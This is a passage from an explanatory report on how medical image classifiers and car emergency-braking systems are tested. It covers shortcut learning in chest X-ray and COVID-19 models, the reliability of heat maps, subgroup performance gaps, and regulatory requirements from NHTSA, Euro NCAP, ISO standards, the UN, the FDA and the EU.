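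Testers can look for hidden groups in three ways. An expert can list the groups in advance and label the test images accordingly, but may leave out an important one. An expert can instead look for a pattern in the classifier's mistakes, which works only if the pattern is visible and common enough to notice. Software can also cluster the images and compare error rates between clusters, but a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

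A radiologist labelled hip fractures by position and appearance, which revealed weaknesses in a fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994.

| | Fractures | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

The detector missed about 2% of all fractures but 10% of the subtle ones. It could have been most useful on the subtle fractures, because doctors would probably have found most of the displaced ones without help.

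Not every gap of this kind is dangerous. On MURA, the collection of arm and hand X-rays, a network reached an AUROC of 0.98 for images showing metal implants but only 0.76 for worn, arthritic joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think the lower score matters little in practice, because arthritis is rarely urgent or unexpected.

### Chest drains as a clue to a collapsed lung

Their result for pneumothorax was more worrying. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a publicly available network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

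| | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall AUROC was 0.87, about the same as in the published work that the network reproduced. But patients with a drain are already being treated. The software would be most useful for patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet, and it did much worse on them.

The original test set could not have revealed this. Its images came from the same hospital as the training images, so drains were just as common in both. A network that relied on them would therefore score well. The labels recorded the pneumothorax but not the drain. A larger test set from the same source would have had the same faults.

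The comparison doesn't prove that the network used the drain itself, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which may also be easier to see. Digitally removing the drains and rerunning the network would separate the two explanations. The shortcut also isn't inevitable. As described earlier, the commercial product CXR-AID showed no sign of it in Tokyo.

Clustering also revealed the problem. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On MURA, the method barely separated the known groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a possible reason why clustering fails. Training makes networks insensitive to incidental differences between images,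 so their internal features may no longer contain the difference a researcher is looking for.

### Hospital markings in COVID-19 datasets

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported excellent results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. All of its negative images came from ChestX-ray14, a set of X-rays from one US hospital, and its 408 positive images came from a collection that other researchers had assembled from scientific articles and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

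A test set drawn from the same two sources as the training set contains the same differences between them. DeGrave and colleagues made sure that no patient had images in both sets, but this didn't help, because the clues came from the source rather than the patient. Their network did very well on this test set but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

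The researchers checked other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks did no better on the Spanish images. Some patients who test positive for the virus have normal X-rays, so the researchers also tried counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

To find out what the network was using, the researchers made saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. They also trained a generative model to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and vice versa. The model changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also added and removed side markers.

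Finally, they tested these suspicions by experiment. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the odds by more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the network responded to the markers and the shoulders, but not how strongly it responded on average.

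A test at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, even at unfamiliar hospitals. If staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed, from the front, a network can use the beam's direction as a sign of illness and still do well at each new hospital. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of the disease. They didn't measure how much shortcuts contributed to the performance that remained in Spain, so this conclusion is partly an inference.

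### Test sets that expose shortcuts

Researchers can remove a shortcut from a test set by choosing patients so that the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* reports that networks could identify the scanner model from the X-ray alone with an AUROC of 1.00, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79. They detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78.

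| Test set | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random patients | 0.78 |
| Fracture risk balanced across patient traits | 0.67 |
| Balanced across patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

A value of 0.52 is no better than guessing, so the network had learned almost nothing about fractures beyond what it could infer from the circumstances of the X-ray. This kind of test reuses existing images, which avoids the expense of collecting new ones. However, it works only for variables that the hospital has recorded, and hospitals rarely record details such as the typeface of their side markers.

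*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to search for cues without such records. It uses networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a popular public COVID-19 dataset, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts. Three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither, though they could still contain cues that the networks weren't built to detect.

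Newer networks still focus on lettering in images. In a vision transformer, components called attention heads determine how much weight each patch of the image gets. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined one head that concentrated on written annotations in the corners of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. In one image, it gave a single patch of text 35% of its weight, about 68 times what the patch would get if all patches were weighted equally. Other heads also contribute to the output, so this doesn't show that the text changed any diagnosis.

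### Heat maps and anatomical templates

Heat maps helped DeGrave and colleagues find shortcuts, and many products show doctors such maps as a reason to trust a result. In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India, tested whether heat maps deserve that trust. They examined four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) using three public chest X-ray datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax. They compared the models' maps with regions marked by radiologists and with simple anatomical templates, according to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps") on the Russian technology site iXBT.

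A template shows where a finding usually occurs, averaged over many patients. Fluid around the lungs, for example, tends to collect at the bottom of the chest. A template that always highlights that area will overlap with most of the outlines radiologists draw around fluid, even though it contains no information about the individual patient.

On typical cases, the models' heat maps were no more accurate than the templates. Only the atypical cases, in which the finding differed clearly from the average, provided evidence that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma had located it in the image. A benchmark made up mostly of typical cases could therefore give a model a good localisation score for highlighting the usual place.

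In a study of 124 cases, an automatic score ranked MAIRA-2's heat maps first, but two radiologists preferred MedGemma's (The New Indian Express, *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*). The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful to a doctor, who also needs to examine the area around a finding. Localisation got worse when the researchers withheld the diagnosis from the models. This may mean that a model first chooses a diagnosis and then highlights the matching part of the chest, in which case the map isn't independent evidence for the diagnosis.

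*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found that, across 637 cases, 3.7% of MedGemma's attention fell inside the box around the true finding, compared with 4.8% to 5.2% for randomly placed boxes. Heat maps from conventional chest X-ray classifiers did better than chance in the same study. But in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the brightest point of the heat map fell inside the radiologists' outline for only 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with another, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point.

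Because a heat map may misrepresent what the network uses, a misplaced one doesn't prove that a diagnosis rests on a shortcut. The templates show that a shortcut is still possible when the map is well placed. Heat maps are best used to suggest a cue that an experiment can then test by changing the image, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used them.

An even simpler check is to leave out the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests a text-only version of MedGemma, which can't process images, on 80 questions about chest X-rays. The model answered 83.8% correctly, while three human readers scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. The sample is too small to show that the model was better than the best reader, but a high score on these questions is no evidence that a model used the X-ray.

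### Benchmarks for rare diseases

Most of the datasets described earlier cover a small number of common findings. The CXR-LT challenges, named after the "long tail" of rare conditions, add labels for uncommon findings to the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. The 2023 challenge scored entrants on 26 findings and the 2024 challenge on 45. In 2024, entrants also had to recognise five findings that were missing from the training labels.

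CXR-LT ranks entries by mean average precision, which gives rare and common findings equal weight, so a classifier can't make up for poor results on rare diseases by doing well on pneumonia. The winner in 2023 reached 0.372, which looks low partly because precision falls with prevalence. If one image in 1,000 shows a finding, a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.001. Most of the labels come from text mining, so a few misread reports can noticeably change the score for a very rare finding. The organisers therefore added a smaller, manually labelled test set in 2024.

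An average over 45 findings can also hide a failure on one of them, and if that finding is rare, there are few test cases to detect the failure. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a chest X-ray dataset from 2026, has eight test cases of congenital heart disease, ten of bronchitis and 22 of interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue). The 95% confidence intervals for AUROC in these classes are 0.24 to 0.41 wide, so a measured AUROC of 0.80 could come from an excellent classifier or a poor one.

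RadLE 2.0, the second edition of Radiology's Last Exam, tests models on difficult cases and, as described earlier, deducts points for confident errors. On accuracy alone, the best models came close to the radiologists, according to The Decoder. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted almost every case and were often confidently wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to pass to a doctor. The benchmark's 200 cases cover many diseases, so it can't establish how often a model misses any particular one. A clinic would also see a much larger share of easy cases.

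OpenMIBOOD (Gutbrod et al., 2025) tests out-of-distribution detection on tissue slides, endoscopy images and brain scans. It combines 14 datasets and distinguishes familiar content that looks different, for example because of another scanner, from content that is slightly or completely unfamiliar. This matters because a hospital may want a warning about an unknown disease but not about every new scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods and found that those that worked well on everyday photographs often didn't work well on medical images.

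Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to stomach and bowel biopsies. In their data, the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and the other 10% included 56 different diseases, many of them cancers. They trained networks only on common findings and used them to flag tissue that looked different from these. For rare diseases absent from training, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.95 in the stomach and 0.91 in the bowel. Xi (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* that the best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle changes in the tissue.

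This test is more realistic than showing a network images from another part of the body, because the rare diseases came from the same kind of biopsy as the common ones. Its main weakness is the same as the hip fracture detector's, since a tired pathologist is also most likely to miss subtle disease.

### Ten jaw tumours

*AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a study in *BMC Oral Health* in which researchers trained a classifier to distinguish abscesses, cysts and tumours on panoramic dental X-rays. Laboratory examination of the tissue was the reference standard. The classifier's accuracy was 96.4% on its training images but 71.1% on 90 test cases, where it recognised none of the tumours.

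Yesil doesn't give the number of tumours, but the published percentages fit a test set with 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and 10 tumours.

| | Cases | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Abscesses | 40 | 35 (87.5%) |
| Cysts | 40 | 29 (72.5%) |
| Tumours | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 64 (71.1%) |

The 96.4% is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform on new patients, because it was measured on images the classifier had already learned from. Even a high test accuracy wouldn't have been reassuring, since the classifier could have scored 89% by identifying every abscess and cyst while missing every tumour. The balanced accuracy of 53.3% was a clearer warning.

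Ten tumours are enough to reveal a severe problem but too few to measure it, because a classifier that recognised one tumour in four would still miss all ten about 6% of the time.

The researchers trained a second network to outline and name lesions. It located six of the ten tumours and named three correctly. Yesil argues that two different networks failed on the same disease, so the fault must lie in the data. The second network's results don't support this well, because it located a larger share of the tumours than of the cysts (60% compared with 37.5%) and named almost the same share of each correctly. It is still plausible that the classifier failed because its training data contained too few tumours, but the outlining network had trouble with all three conditions.

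### Skin colour, sex and race

A classifier may also do badly on patients of a particular skin colour, sex, age or race. Daneshjou and colleagues published the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset in 2022 to test for differences by skin colour. It contains 656 photographs from Stanford clinics, all with a biopsy result, and about as many show the darkest skin types as the lightest. One network they tested was trained on HAM10000, which consists mainly of images of light skin. Its AUROC for telling malignant from benign lesions was 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57 on the darkest.

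Further training on some of the new images closed the gap, which suggests that the original training data caused much of it. Dermatologists who judged the same photographs also did worse on dark skin. Labels based on doctors' opinions of photographs may therefore be less accurate for dark skin, and a classifier tested against them could seem better than it is.

Each of the two groups had only about 50 malignant lesions. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28 for the 0.15 gap in AUROC, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance but could be negligible or large. If a classifier found 70% of the 48 cancers on the darkest skin, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, and it would be larger for a single type of cancer.

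MEDFAIR, a 2022 benchmark by Zong, Yang and Hospedales, compares methods for reducing such gaps. It tests eleven training methods on several kinds of medical image and measures the gaps between groups such as men and women or younger and older patients. Ordinary training often produced gaps, but none of the methods designed to reduce them was consistently better. The gaps also depended considerably on how the final version of a network was chosen. A developer who picks the version with the best average accuracy may get a larger gap than one who picks the version that does best in its weakest group.

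Some tests find almost no gap in AUROC between groups of patients. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, a network that identified normal X-rays in CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.87 for white patients, 0.88 for both Asian and Black patients, and 0.87 for both women and men. But a model can have the same AUROC for two groups and still miss a larger share of the sick patients in one of them. This happens when everyone in that group tends to get lower scores than equally ill people in the other, and the same threshold is used for both. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2026), which reports results separately for women and men, GPT-5.4 had the best AUROC of the models tested but caught a very low share of the sick patients.

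Many datasets don't allow such a comparison. MultiCaRe-Thorax doesn't record age, sex or race, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that most training methods for protecting weak groups assume that developers know which group each patient belongs to. Where the information exists, testing many groups can produce false alarms. If a classifier works equally well for everyone and a developer tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about one will appear to differ by chance. The developer then needs new patients from that group to find out whether the difference is real.

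## What do regulators, standards and safety ratings require?

The benchmarks described so far are voluntary. To sell a car or a medical product, companies also have to satisfy regulators, and carmakers want good independent safety ratings. The requirements range from a track test with a fixed pass mark to a written argument that the product is safe. Tests with a clear pass mark cover few conditions, and the broader requirements let the company choose most of its evidence.

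### A pass mark for emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't reacted. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set minimum performance requirements for it in 2024 in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). The current text is *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A car fails if it touches the target vehicle or mannequin in a test. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can test them afterwards.

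The standard includes these tests with pedestrian mannequins:

| | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult crosses from the left, faster | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child steps out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walks ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

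NHTSA can choose any speed within these ranges, so a manufacturer can't tune the system to a single speed. The night tests take place at no more than 0.2 lux, about as dark as a moonlit road, once with low beams and once with high beams.

In the night crossing test, the mannequin starts 4 metres to the side of the car's path and walks at 5 km/h, so it reaches the middle of the path in about 2.9 seconds. A car travelling at 60 km/h that would reach the same point at the same time is about 48 metres away when the mannequin starts walking. According to the braking formula introduced earlier, with a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, the car must brake at 3.2 m/s² to stop in time if the software reacts as soon as the mannequin moves. If the software reacts 1.5 seconds later, the car must brake at 7.7 m/s². If it reacts two seconds later, the car must brake at about 14 m/s², which is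 more than tyres can deliver.

The test excludes much of what makes night driving dangerous. The road is dry, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain, fog or low sun ahead. Apart from the test equipment, nothing stands within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path. The child mannequin is used only in daylight. The mannequins meet fixed specifications, so the test wouldn't reveal the failure that Kidd and Spivey found with reflective strips.

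The standard also requires the brakes to respond to a vehicle ahead at up to 145 km/h, but it tests them only up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver brakes as well. The false-alarm tests cover only two scenes, both in daylight, in which the car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. The car fails if the system adds braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more.

FMVSS 127 requires the car to check continuously for faults, including blocked sensors, and to warn the driver. This addresses a gap in the corruption benchmarks, which don't test whether a system notices that its perception is failing. The current standard has no test for this requirement, but an amendment NHTSA proposed in November 2026 would add one, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

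The same proposal would delay the compliance date, which is currently 1 September 2029 for large manufacturers. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to move this to 1 September 2031 because preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that the systems struggle at high speeds and in low light. Some trade outlets described the delay as settled, but the 2029 date applies unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

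NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers sued in early 2025 to block it, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. NHTSA's 2023 tests weaken that claim somewhat, because one of the five cars passed every scenario, although the other four failed at least two each, according to Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*. The car that passed was the smallest and lightest of the five. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras for pedestrian detection, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary sensors struggle. The tests covered braking for pedestrians, but the industry objects mainly to the requirement to avoid vehicles ahead at up to 100 km/h.

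### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that rates car safety in stars, has no legal power, but carmakers design for its tests because buyers look at the ratings. Its *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) already included pedestrian tests in low light. The US has a similar ratings programme, but NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to it by one model year.

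Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol for crash avoidance responds to the worry that cars do well on the test track and worse on the road. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues describe its "standard range" as a grid of conventional track tests at different speeds and impact positions. The carmaker predicts the result for every cell, and Euro NCAP bases the score on these predictions after checking some randomly chosen cells on the track.

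Random checks discourage large exaggerations but can miss small ones. Suppose a carmaker wrongly predicts a pass in five of 100 cells. A laboratory that checks ten cells at random has a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five.

The "robustness layers" then vary the conditions. Some test perception, with different kinds of target, bad weather, dirt on the car, darkness, glare or clutter beside the road. Others test the car's decisions, with small changes in how the target moves or with a human driver instead of a steering robot. Carmakers usually have to pass track tests for the decision layers, whereas much of the evidence for the perception layers comes from driving on public roads. Road data are more realistic, but conditions such as fog can't be reproduced exactly to compare competing cars.

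Perez and colleagues, most of whom work for the Spanish testing company Applus+ IDIADA, measured how the layers affect the sensors themselves. They mounted a production camera behind the windscreen of a saloon car and a production long-range radar in its grille, then drove towards target cars on a test track. Satellite positioning gave the true distance to within 2 cm. They recorded how often each sensor detected the target at distances up to 150 metres, and the errors in its measurements of the target's position and speed.

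| What changed | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Night instead of day | Far fewer detections, larger errors in distance and speed | No significant effect |
| Target's heading | Fewer detections beyond 100 m, larger distance errors below 100 m | Larger sideways error |
| Target's speed | No significant effect | Slightly larger distance error in two tests |
| Objects beside the road | No significant effect | Slightly larger distance error |
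| Target's acceleration or starting position | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The difference between the sensors at night is plausible, since radar supplies its own signal and a camera depends on the available light. The measure of detection was generous. A reading counted if it was within 5 metres of the target or, for distant targets, within 15% of the distance, so at 100 metres it could be almost 15 metres off. Both sensors had a narrow view, so when the target car crossed from the side, neither usually detected it early enough for the researchers to judge the effect of a layer.

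Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting their control software instead of buying better sensors. The experiment only partly supports this. It did not test rain, fog, dirt, glare or unusual-looking targets, and the researchers expect weather and appearance to have a significant effect. All of the targets were cars. Pedestrians reflect much less radar energy than cars, so a radar that detects cars at night may not compensate for a camera that misses people.

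### Known and unknown hazards

Track tests can include only hazards that someone has thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022 on the safety of the intended functionality (hazards without a broken component), also covers hazards that nobody has identified yet. It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | An adult crosses in daylight and the car brakes | A harmless scene that no engineer has considered |
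| Hazardous | The camera misses dark clothing on a wet night | The car ignores a pedestrian in reflective strips, before anyone has tested this |

The examples don't come from the standard. Developers first look for "triggering conditions", such as glare or an unusual object, that could cause a dangerous reaction. They then improve the system or restrict its operational design domain until the known hazards are acceptably rare. To find unknown hazards, they drive on public roads, vary scenarios at random in simulation and study accidents, moving each scenario they discover from the unknown column to the known one.

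Developers can't count unknown hazards directly, but they can use past discoveries to estimate how often new kinds will appear. Suppose a test fleet has recorded 200 hazardous encounters, and ten of them were of a kind that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, is that about 10/200, or 5%, of further hazardous encounters will be of a kind not yet seen. This holds only for similar roads and for hazards that someone noticed. ISO 21448 requires developers to set and justify a target for the remaining risk, but it doesn't specify the number.

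ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for the AI components of a car. Developers translate a safety goal for the whole vehicle into requirements for the network, such as the distance at which it must detect a pedestrian. They also have to analyse the network's errors, plan how to monitor it on the road, and show that the training and test data cover the conditions of use. They then connect this evidence to the safety goal in an assurance argument.

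UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies a similar approach to a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that supports a claim with reasons and evidence. For the claim that a car can stop for pedestrians at night, the evidence might include detection distances on dark roads, braking tests and an analysis of which clothing makes pedestrians harder for the system to detect. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor reviews the argument, and the developer must define indicators that would show after launch that a claim was wrong.

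Neither document sets a minimum detection score. That makes sense because products have different sensors and operating domains, and the detection distance a vehicle needs depends on its speed and brakes. The main objection is that the company chooses the evidence and has an interest in the conclusion. An assessor can spot a weak step in the company's argument but may not notice a hazard it omits. The standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

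### The UN regulation on automated driving

International vehicle law now includes the safety case. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted common rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The rules were not yet in force in late 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected start date about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft of Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027. It will bind only countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement, which the United States and China have not joined.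 A parallel global technical regulation covers countries with other approval systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires virtual, track and road tests, a safety case and monitoring after launch.

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human and poses no unreasonable risk. Auditors check how the company manages safety, and simulations must meet credibility criteria. After launch, the company must report on how its vehicles perform. A Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

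Negotiators struggled to decide even which road users the car must take into account. An expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition, and others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The negotiators postponed the question, although the draft already lists animal behaviour relevant to driving.

Two days after the UN vote, the US federal regulator, NHTSA, withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA also proposed brake rules for cars without pedals, but these concern stopping distance after the software triggers the brakes, so they don't test whether the software detects an obstacle.

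### How the FDA clears an image classifier

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical image classifiers through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is about as safe and effective. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can go through a separate procedure, De Novo, and manufacturers can then compare later products to it. The FDA requires more extensive evidence for the highest-risk products.

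The evidence required depends on what the software does. If a product moves X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax to the top of a radiologist's list, the manufacturer tests the software alone on images not used for training. The manufacturer reports sensitivity and specificity, and may also have to show that urgent cases reach a doctor sooner. For software that marks findings for a doctor to consider, the FDA often also expects a reader study, in which doctors judge the same images with and without the software. The comparison of residents and specialists in Tokyo, described earlier, had this design.

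Manufacturers usually collect the test images and run the tests themselves, and the FDA reviews the protocol and the results. No single minimum sensitivity applies to every classifier. But the US regulation on radiological triage software requires enough cases from each important group, such as patients with related diseases or images from different equipment, to calculate a confidence interval for that group. This could reveal a classifier that finds pneumothorax only in patients with a chest drain, but someone has to recognise patients without a drain as an important group before the test.

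The public learns much less than the FDA does about how manufacturers validate their algorithms. AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* describes a review of 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2021. The public summaries for 64.2% of them reported that the manufacturer had used clinical data for validation, and only 4% gave participants' demographics.

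Good detection also doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a third of the radiology trials in one analysis excluded pregnant patients, and almost all excluded children. The MIT Critical Data group suggests prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by trials with at least 2,000. These would be valuable for testing everyday use but would provide little evidence about rare failures. For example, if 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, a study of 500 contains about ten cases.

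### Updates after clearance

Retraining a neural network can improve it but may also introduce new errors. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission to the FDA. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the original product, and the company can then make the planned changes without another submission.

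Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a company's plan for updating a model should have three parts: a description of the intended changes, a method for collecting data and for retraining and testing each new version, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. For a pneumothorax classifier, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that sensitivity and specificity on a separate test set stay above stated limits. If a version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. Adding a new diagnosis would normally change the intended use and therefore require a new submission.

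A plan can protect patients only against the drops in performance its test measures. In Tokyo, CXR-AID found 97.4% of large pneumothoraces and 44.9% of small ones, so with equal numbers of each its sensitivity would be about 71%. If an update found 90% of the large ones and 55% of the small ones, overall sensitivity would rise to 72.5%, even though the software would miss almost four times as many large ones. The plan would need a separate limit for large pneumothoraces to block this update, because a limit on overall sensitivity would allow it. Developers who use the same test set repeatedly can also gradually tune new versions to it, as they can with public benchmarks.

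### European device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that the device meets EU law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis generally falls into a risk class that requires review by a notified body, a certification organisation designated by a national authority. The manufacturer submits a clinical evaluation based on its own studies, published research or both. Like the FDA, EU law sets no common minimum sensitivity.

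Manufacturers also have to monitor how their products perform after sale, but they don't have to publish the findings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI*. Hospitals therefore may not see the results most relevant to them.

The EU's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk if it needs a notified body, and adds duties for such products. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the product will be used. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, keep logs, make the product robust against errors and faults, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law.

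The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses. Meanwhile, the device rules continue to apply to medical classifiers.

### The published evidence for products on sale

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, reviewed validation studies of commercial radiology software. They searched a medical literature database and a public register of AI products, and found 545 studies of 252 products from 142 manufacturers. The Dutch publication ICT&health reports how many of these studies gave results for groups defined by sex, age, or race and ethnicity:

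| | Studies |
|---|---|
| All validation studies | 545 |
| Gave the size of at least one group | 392 |
| Gave performance by group | 83 |
| Gave both | 77 (14%) |

The 77 studies covered only 52 products. For the other 200, no study in the review gave both the number of patients in a group and how well the software worked for them. More than half of the products, 135, had only one study of any kind. Research was concentrated on a few products, especially Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with 34 studies, 16 of which reported results for at least one group. Walston and colleagues found no clear improvement in recent years.

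They also examined whether studies of tuberculosis software had enough men and women for a useful comparison. They used the Wilson confidence interval, which remains reasonable for small samples. For a share p among n patients, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If software finds tuberculosis in nine of ten women who have it, the interval runs from 60% to 98%. With 90 of 100, it runs from 83% to 94%. In 67% of the tuberculosis datasets, there may have been too few patients for an analysis by sex. A study can therefore report results for each group and still be unable to detect a serious difference.

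The review covers published studies. Regulators may have seen unpublished results, but that is little help to a hospital choosing between products, whose performance can differ greatly. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of seven commercial products for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays. Their sensitivity on the same patients ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, though part of this range may reflect different operating points.

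Independent comparisons are possible without new laws. In the Netherlands, Project AIR tested several manufacturers' products on the same images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* reports that two products for estimating age from hand X-rays had typical errors of 0.63 and 0.57 years, compared with 0.68 years for human readers. Such projects depend on manufacturers' willingness to take part.

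### Pass marks, company data and rare failures

| | Public pass mark | Who supplies the evidence | Evidence about rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Yes: no contact | Manufacturer certifies; NHTSA can test | Very little |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | Public scoring rules, but no legal minimum | Manufacturer predicts; track tests check a sample | Some varied conditions |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | No | Developer; UL 4600 adds an independent assessor | A search for unknown hazards, with no fixed rate |
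| UN Regulation 185 | Mostly no | Manufacturer, with audits and official approval | Safety case and reports after launch |
| FDA clearance | No general one | Manufacturer; FDA reviews | Results for important groups |
| EU device law and AI Act | No | Manufacturer; notified body reviews | Representative data and monitoring after sale |

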